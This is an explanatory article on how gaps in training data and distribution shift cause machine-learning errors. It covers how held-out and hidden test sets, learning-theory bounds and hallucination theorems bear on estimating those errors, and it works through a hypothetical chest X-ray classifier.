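# Training-data gaps and hidden test sets: how missing data causes AI errors, and how well held-out tests reveal them

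## Training sets, test sets and the target a model is meant to learn

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a model that detects lung infections, for example, developers collect X-rays that someone has already labelled healthy or infected, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those labels. Most of the cases the model is later used on are not in that collection, so it can be wrong wherever the examples were too few, came from the wrong place or were labelled wrongly. Developers have to estimate how often it is wrong by testing it on examples they kept out of training.

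### Examples, loss and error

An example consists of an input and a label. The input is what the model receives, such as an image, a patient record or a passage of text. The label is what Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the "answer" or "result" portion, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Labels need not come from a human annotator. In the main phase of training a language model, the input is text and the label is the next word or word fragment, so developers could train such models on whatever text they found on the web. The training set is the finite collection of examples to which developers fit the model.

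Fitting a model requires a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss. The simplest version, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Algorithms rarely minimise it directly, because the computation is intractable even for very simple models. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that developers instead minimise a smoother substitute and hope that the error rate falls with it. The training loss and the reported error rate are therefore often different quantities, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless result.

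In a hypothetical example, developers train a classifier to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", using 20,000 X-rays from one hospital's archive. That hospital and four others then use the classifier.

The target distribution is the full range of cases the developers intend the model to handle, and how often each occurs. Here it is every chest X-ray the five hospitals will take while they use the classifier. The frequencies matter because a model's error rate can be low among healthy outpatients and high in intensive care, so its overall error rate depends on the mix of patients.

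Write $f$ for the model, $\ell$ for the loss and $D$ for the target distribution. The true error is the expected loss over $D$:

$$R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

The training error is the average loss over the $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ in the training set $S$:

$$\hat R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The generalization gap is the difference between them, $R_D(f) - \hat R_S(f)$.

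Anyone with the training set can compute the training error, but it is a poor guide to the true error. A program that stored all 20,000 X-rays with their labels and answered "no pneumonia" to everything else would have a training error of zero and would miss every new case of pneumonia. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that the target distribution is usually unknown, so the true error usually cannot be computed.

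Much of the theory assumes that the training examples come from the target distribution itself. Masiha, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification*, drop that assumption, and their version of the gap suits the X-ray case better. If $P$ is the source of the training data (the original hospital), the gap splits into two parts:

$$R_D(f) - \hat R_S(f) = [R_D(f) - R_P(f)] + [R_P(f) - \hat R_S(f)]$$

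Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of its training X-rays, on 6% of all X-rays at the original hospital and on 14% at each of the other four, and that all five take equally many. Its true error is then 12.4%, and the gap is 11.4 percentage points. Of these, 6.4 points come from differences between the other hospitals and the original one, and 5 arise because the training set is only a sample of the original hospital's X-rays. More data from the original hospital can shrink the 5 points, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the 6.4. The upper bound that Masiha and colleagues derive contains a term for the mismatch that stays the same size as the training set grows.

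### What the other data sets are for

Developers make many choices that the training algorithm does not, such as the model's size and when to stop training. They compare the resulting versions on a validation set, which contains examples outside the training set. Under the legal definitions in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to tune everything else, and testing data to provide "an independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, calls validation data "tuning data" in its AI glossary because "validation" already has a specific meaning in its regulations.

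The validation score of the chosen version is usually better than its true performance. If developers compare twenty versions and keep the best, the winner is probably good, but it was probably also lucky on those particular X-rays. Developers therefore keep a held-out test set out of both training and tuning, and use it to estimate the true error after they have made their choices.

A test set may not be independent of the training set even when the two share no files. If one X-ray of a patient goes into training and another, taken the next day, goes into the test, the test partly measures whether the model can recognise that patient's ribs. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* therefore recommends that developers address every source of dependence between the sets, including patient, data acquisition and site.

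With a hidden test set, somebody else holds the questions or the answers, and the model's developers cannot see them. In practice, test sets have mostly been public. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recalls that, under statistical theory, researchers should have locked test sets in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to download. Developers use these public tests, called benchmarks, to compare their models.

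A debugging set is a small set of unusually carefully checked examples that developers use to find faults in the model or its training data. For the classifier, it might contain 150 X-rays that three radiologists read together, many of them showing chest drains or badly positioned patients, because the developers suspect the model makes errors on such images. A 30% error rate on this set does not estimate the true error rate, because the developers deliberately over-represented hard cases. After retraining the model to fix the faults they found, they need held-out examples to test whether the fix works for other patients, since a better result on the same 150 X-rays is weak evidence that it does.

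### Three meanings of "ground truth"

All these sets need answers, usually called "ground truth", but definitions of that term differ. Google defines it as reality, "the thing that actually happened". For a model that predicts whether a student will graduate within six years, the ground truth is whether the student did. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines it as the value attached to a labelled item and notes that this value need not match the real world. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes the same split between an external truth and "whatever labelers label". The FDA lists the term as a synonym for "reference standard", the best available method of establishing the true state, which falls somewhere between the two.

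The term "ground truth" is clearer when it refers only to the correct answer, such as whether a patient actually had pneumonia. The recorded answers can be called the answer key, which can consist of labels, reference solutions, or automatic checks such as the tests that generated code has to pass.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction. People choose the categories, the instruments and the experts, and other choices would have produced other answers. Radiologists disagree with one another about the same image, and a radiologist can disagree with their own earlier reading. A widely used mushroom data set labels every species of unknown edibility "poisonous" and does not record which ones those were. When researchers sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types, their classifier reached 74% accuracy. After they merged the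 types into 5, a new classifier reached 92%.

The Mars case supports the argument, because the right number of terrain types depends on what the mission planners need to know. The mushrooms fit it less well, because a mushroom of unknown edibility was either poisonous or not, regardless of what was written in the field guide. Pneumonia seems to lie between the two. What counts as pneumonia is partly a convention, but once doctors have settled it, whether a patient had pneumonia on a given morning does not depend on what anybody wrote in the file. The distinction between the correct answer and the recorded one therefore still holds, but Högberg and colleagues add that somebody has to state what "correct" means, and that the statement may hold only for one setting.

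People also use "ground truth" loosely for a third thing, how well the system does the job it was bought to do. The AI Act calls this "performance" and defines it as the ability of a system "to achieve its intended purpose". If the classifier's purpose is to get antibiotics to patients sooner, it could label every image correctly and still achieve nothing if its alerts reached the ward after the radiologist's report. Even an accurate answer key for the X-rays would not reveal that delay.

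### From a test score to the target, and four places where the inference breaks

A test score measures how often a model's answers differ from the answer key on a particular set of items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions for drawing broader conclusions from that score. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the average loss on the test is a sound estimate of the expected loss over the distribution the items came from. The conditions rarely hold exactly. Google compares independent draws from an unchanging distribution to the ideal gas of physics, which is useful in theory but almost never found in the real world.

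Inferring the true error also requires assuming that the test items come from the target distribution and that the answer key is correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka's formulas compare the model's outputs with the recorded labels, so a test with a faulty key can meet all their conditions and still estimate the wrong quantity. The inference can therefore fail for four reasons: finite sampling, distribution shift, a faulty answer key, or a test that has influenced the model.

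Suppose the developers of the X-ray classifier held out 1,000 X-rays from the original hospital's archive, and the classifier disagrees with the answer key on 60 of them. Its error rate on this test is 6%.

That figure is uncertain because the sample is finite. Another 1,000 X-rays from the same archive would probably give somewhere between 45 and 75 errors. This uncertainty is tolerable for the hospital as a whole, but suppose that only 8 of the 1,000 X-rays show children under five and that the classifier errs on one of them. Its error rate for small children might be 2% or 40%, and the test cannot distinguish the two. The sampling gap is the part of the classifier's error that would vanish if the developers could train on unlimited X-rays from the same archive. It is likely to be large for small children because the archive holds few X-rays of them. A random split also puts few of those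 X-rays in the test set, so the test is least informative about the patients on whom the model is most likely to fail.

Distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and the target distribution, and a test drawn from that same source cannot detect it. All 1,000 test X-rays come from the original hospital, so the score estimates the 6% error there, not the 12.4% across all five hospitals. A million more X-rays from the same archive would make that estimate very precise, but the developers would be just as wrong about the other four hospitals. If one hospital uses portable scanners, the mix of images changes while the correct answer to each image stays the same. This is called covariate shift. If tuberculosis is common in another hospital's district, a shadow that meant pneumonia at the original hospital may more often mean something else. This change in the relation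 between input and correct answer is called concept shift. To detect either kind, the developers need X-rays from those hospitals.

So far we have assumed that the answer key is perfect. Suppose instead that 40 of its 1,000 entries are wrong because a hurried radiologist misread the image. If the classifier got all 40 of those X-rays right, then 40 of its 60 apparent errors are not errors, and its real error rate is 2%. If it repeated the radiologist's mistake all 40 times, it made those 40 errors in addition to the 60, and its real error rate is 10%. The measured error rate is 6% in both cases. The second case is plausible because the same radiologists' reports supplied the training labels, and a model trained on those labels will reproduce some of the radiologists' habitual mistakes. Wrong labels need not be rare, either. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning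 Benchmarks* (2021) put their average share in ten test sets at 3.3% or more.

To check the key fairly, experts have to re-read some of the X-rays on which the model and the key agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Re-reading the disagreements alone can only improve the model's score, because it finds the cases in which the model was right and the key wrong but misses those in which both made the same mistake. Högberg and colleagues note that hospitals may use the same label somewhat differently, so adding X-rays from the other four hospitals to deal with distribution shift can also make the key worse.

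The remaining problem is a test that has influenced the model. Leakage occurs when test questions, answers or hidden checks enter the training data. It can happen by accident, for example when an archive keeps copies of some test X-rays under other file names and the copies end up in the training set. Adaptive reuse can influence the model without any leak. If developers run version after version on the same 1,000 X-rays and keep whichever scores best, the held-out test gradually becomes a second validation set, and its score overstates the model's performance as a validation score does. One remedy, from Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), is to let developers consult the held-out data only through an algorithm whose replies barely depend on any single example.

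*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies the routes by which information about the answers can reach a model, and concludes that a private test set closes only the direct one, in which test items enter the training data. If the hidden test consists of X-rays from published case reports, for example, a model trained on medical literature may have learned from those cases without seeing the test. A model with web access can also look up an answer during the test. Whether it does so depends on the particular run, so the test's builders cannot guarantee in advance that it won't. Hardt adds that evaluators generally do not know what was in the training data of models trained on huge collections of web text, so they cannot easily rule any of this out.

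The cleanest check would be to test the classifier on X-rays that the hospitals take after the developers have finished it, since those images cannot have been in its training data or influenced anyone's choice of version. But patients and scanners also change over time. If the classifier does worse on the new X-rays, the drop alone does not show whether the old score was inflated or the cases became harder.

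## What theory says a finite sample leaves unlearned

In the X-ray example, 5 of the 11.4 percentage points in the generalization gap arose because the training set was only a sample of the original hospital's X-rays. Learning theorists have worked out how large this sampling gap can get and, in some cases, the smallest it can be. The answers depend on whether the unseen cases follow a pattern that the training examples reveal.

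### Why generalization needs assumptions

A training set gives the correct answers for the inputs it contains but, taken alone, implies nothing about any other input. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, make this precise. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. Four combinations of answers are possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both kinds right under one combination, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its average error across the four is 1/2. A learner that predicts the opposite of every pattern it has seen has the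 same average error.

The same counting works for any finite number of inputs, as long as the training set leaves some out. No learner beats chance on inputs it has not seen when its accuracy is averaged over all possible targets.

The obvious objection to the No Free Lunch theorems is that their average gives every possible target equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones. Rao and colleagues, early critics whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the real distribution of targets favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify the equal weights, and has not done so. They seem right, though the two sides disagree less about practice than this exchange suggests. Wolpert never claimed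 that all algorithms do equally well in the real world, and his later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), ties an algorithm's performance to how well it is "aligned" with the targets that actually occur.

A weaker result holds without the equal weights. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some target on which it does badly and another learner does well. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sketches the proof, which uses the average over targets only as an intermediate step. Suppose the training set covers at most half of the possible inputs, and a coin flip decides the answer to each input. The learner is expected to be wrong on half of the inputs it has not seen, so its expected error over all inputs is at least 1/4. Some target must therefore give it an error of at least 1/4, and a learner that happened to output that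 target would make no errors.

So every learner needs an inductive bias, or a built-in preference for some targets over others. The developers of the X-ray classifier might assume that a shadow means the same thing if it appears a centimetre further left. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take such an assumption as an explicit input, because developers first choose a set of candidate models and the algorithm picks the one that fits best. Theory can't certify the choice of candidates, but it can give the amount of data the algorithm needs to choose among them.

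### The price of choosing among many models

Write $R_P(f)$ for a model's error over the source of the training data and $\hat R_S(f)$ for its error on the $n$ training examples, as before. For a single model that the developers picked before they drew the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading training error:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat R_S(f)-R_P(f)|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

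A trained model does not meet this condition. The algorithm picked it because it did well on these very examples, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) identifies that dependence as the flaw in applying Hoeffding's inequality directly. The remedy is to demand that the training error be close to $R_P$ for every candidate at once, so that it no longer matters which one the algorithm picks. If the set $H$ contains $|H|$ candidates, the chance that at least one of them misleads is at most the sum of their separate chances, $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

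$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose 20 yes-or-no settings define a model, which gives $2^{20}$ candidates, a little over a million. The developers want every candidate's training error to be within 5 percentage points of its true error ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) with 95% probability ($\delta = 0.05$). Then $\ln|H|$ is 13.86, $\ln(2/\delta) = \ln 40$ is 3.69, and the denominator $2\varepsilon^2$ is 0.005, so they need about 3,510 examples.

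For one model fixed in advance, 738 examples are enough. Choosing among a million candidates requires less than five times as much data, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But getting within 1 percentage point instead of 5 takes 25 times as many examples, or about 87,800 for a million candidates. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the general form of such bounds as the square root of complexity over $n$, where complexity is the logarithm of the number of candidates.

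The bound guarantees that the training error is close to the true error, but not that either is low. If all million candidate models are bad at reading X-rays, 3,510 examples are enough to measure their high error rates fairly accurately. A larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a good model, but it takes more data to estimate every candidate's error with the same accuracy.

### Why these bounds say little about large networks

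A small neural network with a million 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the formula requires about 2.2 billion examples. With the 20,000 X-rays of the earlier example, it guarantees only that the true error at the original hospital is within about 1,665 percentage points of the training error. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because two error rates can never differ by more than 100 percentage points.

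The standard measure for infinite sets of models is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For networks built from simple on-off units, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives an upper limit on this number that grows slightly faster than the number of parameters. The resulting bound on error is useful only when there are at least roughly as many examples as parameters, but many networks that work well are trained on far fewer examples.

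*From Approximation to Emergence* recounts an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that shows why any bound of this type has to be too loose to be useful. They trained networks on real inputs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted those labels almost perfectly but could only score at chance on new examples. A bound that covers every model the network could become must therefore allow for a gap that large between training and test accuracy, even when the labels are real and the network generalizes well. The bound is true, but it ignores the data and the training procedure, which are presumably the main reasons the network generalizes.

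More recent bounds depend on how many bits it takes to describe the particular model that training produced. A model that takes $C$ bits to describe is one of at most $2^C$, so the example with 20 yes-or-no settings roughly covers any model with a 20-bit description. Shorter descriptions give tighter bounds. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to billion-parameter language models that they trained further on tasks with automatically checkable answers. They encoded the whole change to the model in a handful of numbers, in the extreme case just one, and counted only the bits needed to describe that change. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy they could guarantee was within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured.

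This is real progress, but it has limits. The starting model adds nothing to the bound only because it does not depend on the new training prompts, so the guarantee would not hold if those prompts had leaked into its earlier training. The guarantee also applies to the compressed model and need not hold for the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes this point about an earlier result for a version of Llama 2 with 2 bits per parameter. A bound can also be non-vacuous but only slightly better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) certifies a loss of at most 14.84 bits for the small language model GPT-2, while guessing uniformly among all the fragments in its vocabulary would give a loss of 15.62 bits. In practice, held-out examples are still a much better way to find out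 how well a large network generalizes.

### Facts with no pattern

The discussion so far concerns targets with some regularity to find, but facts such as birthdays have none. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's, so the no-free-lunch assumption that every answer to an unseen question is equally likely is roughly true for such facts. A model can learn them only from examples that contain them, so the sampling gap depends on how many are missing from the training set.

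Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything not yet seen in a sample, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The estimated probability that the next such statement from the same source will concern somebody new is 200/1,000, or 0.2. This works because if we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, the chance that the other 999 do not cover that person is exactly 0.2. A new statement is nearly the same case, except that we compare it with 1,000 statements instead of 999.

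The estimate requires no knowledge of how many people there are or how often each comes up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With 1,000 observations, the estimate has a 95% probability of being within about 0.16 of the truth, and with a million, within about 0.005. The estimate gives the size of the gap but does not identify the people in it.

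*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) connects the missing mass to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Its theorem applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A language model is calibrated in the paper's sense if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source of its training text. Such a model must give some probability to statements it has never seen, because the source does. If it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The hallucination rate is then at least about the singleton rate, minus the model's miscalibration and some smaller terms.

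Kalai and Vempala's theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only arbitrary facts, such as that a certain person had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of the training posts about such facts state one that appears nowhere else in the data, about half of the model's own statements of this kind should be false. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of research articles, most of which appear in many places, or to get arithmetic wrong, since it follows rules. When a model does invent references, there must be another cause, perhaps its limited capacity.

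### From writing text to judging it

The 2025 paper extends this to models that respond to prompts and can output "I don't know". Its central idea is that a model which generates only valid text must in some sense be able to distinguish valid text from invalid, so generating text without errors is hard wherever validity is hard to judge.

A finite collection of plausible texts consists of valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. Training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$.

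Now set up a judging task. Half of its items come from $p$, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the judge's error rate, where the letters stand for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

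$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability that $p$ gives to those texts. It no longer means a failure probability.

The judge can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. The model generates each accepted error with probability above $1/|E|$, but that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the judging task. The model therefore generates accepted errors at least twice as often as they occur in the task.

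Now suppose the valid texts that the judge rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, which adds 15 percentage points to its error rate. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its probability to the texts the judge rejects. At most $|V|$ of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for no more than $|V|/|E|$. The rest of the 30% must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

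With prompts, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A birthday question has 2 valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the correction is about 0.005.

The other correction, $\delta$, is small because of how models are pretrained. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by minimising a loss that is higher when the model gives low probability to what actually comes next. If the model gave its accepted texts too much or too little probability in total, multiplying all those probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss. A model that has reached a minimum should therefore have a $\delta$ near zero. Kalai and colleagues support this with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However,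 those measurements come from multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala had noted that this is not the kind of calibration their theory uses, so the GPT-4 data are weaker support than the argument from the loss.

The inequality also covers errors that more data would not fix. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so after "out of" it cannot use the opening "She lost it" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". On an even mixture of "she" and "he" sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time, however many sentences it was trained on. A high error rate alone therefore does not show that the training data has a gap.

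### The singleton-rate bound

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each prompt has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The training text gives this answer with some probability and otherwise reads "I don't know". On people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, the judge can do no better than a coin flip. Its error rate is then at least about half the missing mass, and doubling it gives back the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With $N$ training examples and singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$, the result is that, with at least 99% probability,

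$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$.

Kalai and colleagues say informally that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. That holds only for very large $N$. With 1,000 examples, the sample-size term is 2.4 and the bound guarantees nothing. With a million, the term is 0.12 and the guaranteed error rate is about 8%. With 100 million, the guaranteed rate reaches 18% for a model with $\delta = 0$. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most about 20% in that case, so the bound is nearly as strong as possible for large training sets. Miao and Kearns have since tested the relation experimentally.

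The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher where these assumptions fail, which is plausible, since false training text gives a model more falsehoods to repeat. The bound also assumes that answers are independent of each other. Where this fails, error rates can be lower, because a model can get some unseen answers right by predicting them from others, and the bound no longer applies to those answers.

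Most importantly, "I don't know" counts as a valid response, never as an error. The singleton rate ignores it, so a prompt whose only recorded response is "I don't know" is not a singleton. A model that abstains on every question therefore has an error rate of zero. It doesn't violate the theorem, because it is badly calibrated. Suppose the training text answers 90% of birthday questions. The abstaining model accepts only "I don't know", to which it gives probability 1 and the training distribution gives 0.1, so $\delta$ is 0.9. As a judge it rejects every correct date, so $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is also 0.9. The two terms cancel, so the inequality gives no positive lower bound on the model's error rate.

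A model that abstains on everything is useless, but a much better model can avoid errors in the same way. It answers as the training text does about everyone it has seen, and says "I don't know" about everyone else. By the same arithmetic, its $\delta$ equals the missing mass. If that is 0.2, a miscalibration of 0.2 is enough to remove every error. The theorem is therefore about models that abstain about as often as their training text does, which is rarely, because people seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday.

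### What the innovation result adds

If calibration forces errors, a model might avoid them by giving up calibration in some other way. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that nearly every other way fails within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. The innovation rate is easier to measure than calibration because it depends only on the model and the training data, not on the unknown source.

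One direction is immediate. If all the training data are true, every false statement lies outside them, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. The converse takes two assumptions: at most $K$ statements are true, and given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. With $U$ the set of unseen statements, each of them is then true with probability at most $K/|U|$. For any $\eta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, Das and Srivastava prove that

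$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{innovation rate}\times\left(1-\frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. If there are a million truths and a trillion unseen statements, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of what the model innovates is false.

This formula does not depend on calibration or the size of the training set. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound had a correction term that grew with the training set, which left open whether enough data might eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava show that a model that innovates at a given rate hallucinates at nearly the same rate however much data it was trained on. More data can still help a calibrated model by leaving less unseen, and so less to innovate about.

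Das and Srivastava's experiment provides weaker support. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous few, then had a human and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely tracked the share absent from the training data. But such models mostly copy their training data or produce garbled text, and a text that could be a review can still be false. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relation holds for modern language models.

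### Is hallucination inevitable?

These theorems are about how often language models hallucinate. They do not prove that language models will always hallucinate, though commentators often cite them as proof. The claim is trivially true of a model that gives every text some probability, since it will eventually produce a false one, but this does not determine how often. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as showing that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample, a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, the models that come straight out of pretraining.

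The innovation theorem's seemingly stronger case for inevitability, that only a model that never innovates is safe, depends on the assumption that no unseen string is more likely to be true than any other. That assumption is about right for birthdays but false for sums, since a calculator can produce a correct sum that appears in no training text.

Much of what people want from language models falls between sums, which follow a rule, and birthdays, which are arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no probability for unseen truths, so no learner could ever discover anything. But models do make discoveries. During the team's work, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

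Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore replace the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They distinguish a "frontier" of statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle from the much larger region of arbitrary statements around it. If the statements a model proposes from the frontier are true with average probability $\gamma$, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among them is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the model produces one falsehood per discovery, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ it produces one for every nine discoveries.

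In the original theory, a high singleton rate only forces errors, but here it also raises the limit on how much a model can discover. The team's experiments with chemical formulas and DNA sequences are consistent with this. A model that makes discoveries will still produce some falsehoods, since no candidate on the frontier is certain. But the ratio describes what the model proposes, which may differ from what reaches a user. Das and Srivastava similarly note of their own theorem that if something can check the model's outputs, feedback may reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

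The theorems show that hallucination is inevitable for a calibrated base model on arbitrary facts, at roughly the singleton rate. They do not show this for language models in general. A finite sample makes ignorance unavoidable, but a model that has never seen a person's birthday can abstain or look it up instead of guessing and being wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after pretraining largely because tests give no credit for "I don't know".

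## What theory says when training and target data differ

In the X-ray example, 6.4 percentage points of the 11.4-point generalization gap came from differences between the original hospital and the other four. Whether developers can correct for such a difference, or even measure it, depends on which part of the data has changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

As before, $P$ is the source of the training data and $D$ is the target distribution. Each factors in two ways: into a mix of inputs and the answers that go with each input, $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, or into a mix of answers and the inputs that go with each answer, $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. The standard types of shift are:

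- covariate shift: $D(x)\neq P(x)$, but $D(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$
- label shift: $D(y)\neq P(y)$, but $D(x\mid y)=P(x\mid y)$
- concept shift: $D(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$

Label shift usually involves concept shift too. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, 47% of those with the shadow have it. If an outbreak raises the pneumonia rate to 30%, 77% of those with the shadow have it. Label shift has its own name because the new mix of labels explains the whole change, and developers can often work out that mix without any target labels. In this example, if the shadow appears on 31% of the new X-rays, the pneumonia rate must be 30%.

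Concept shift can also arise from the way people enter a data set. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a model trained to predict cholesterol from blood pressure in people who complained of chest pain. It overestimates everyone else's cholesterol at any given blood pressure. They measure covariate shift and concept shift in bits and show that the two add up to the total shift. They also prove that concept shift sets a minimum for the sum of a model's errors on the training and target populations. A flexible model that fits the training population perfectly must therefore make errors on the target.

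### Reweighting the examples

Under covariate shift, developers can estimate the target error from source examples, provided they know how the mix of inputs has changed. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the standard derivation. Write $r(x)$ for the model's average loss on input $x$, which is the same at source and target because $P(y\mid x)$ has not changed. Multiplying and dividing by $P(x)$ gives

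$$R_D(f)=\sum_x D(x)\,r(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{P(x)}\,r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

where $w(x)=D(x)/P(x)$ is the importance weight. An input that is five times as common in the target as in the source counts five times.

Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of outpatients and 30% of intensive-care patients. Outpatients make up 90% of the training data and intensive-care patients 10%, but the target has equal numbers of both, and nothing else differs. The error rate is $0.9\times5\%+0.1\times30\%=7.5\%$ on the training mix and $0.5\times5\%+0.5\times30\%=17.5\%$ on the target mix. Each patient's weight is their group's share of the target divided by its share of the training data, which is $0.5/0.9=5/9$ for an outpatient and $0.5/0.1=5$ for an intensive-care patient. Applying these weights to the errors on the training mix gives $0.9\times\tfrac59\times5\%+0.1\times5\times30\%=17.5\%$,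 which matches the target error rate. Developers can apply the same weights to the training loss to fit the model to the target mix.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few examples. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 900 outpatients and 100 intensive-care patients, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the 1,000 examples are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. This rule of thumb ignores how the errors are split between the groups. Here most of the target error comes from the intensive-care group, which has only 100 examples, and a direct calculation shows that the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 250 target examples.

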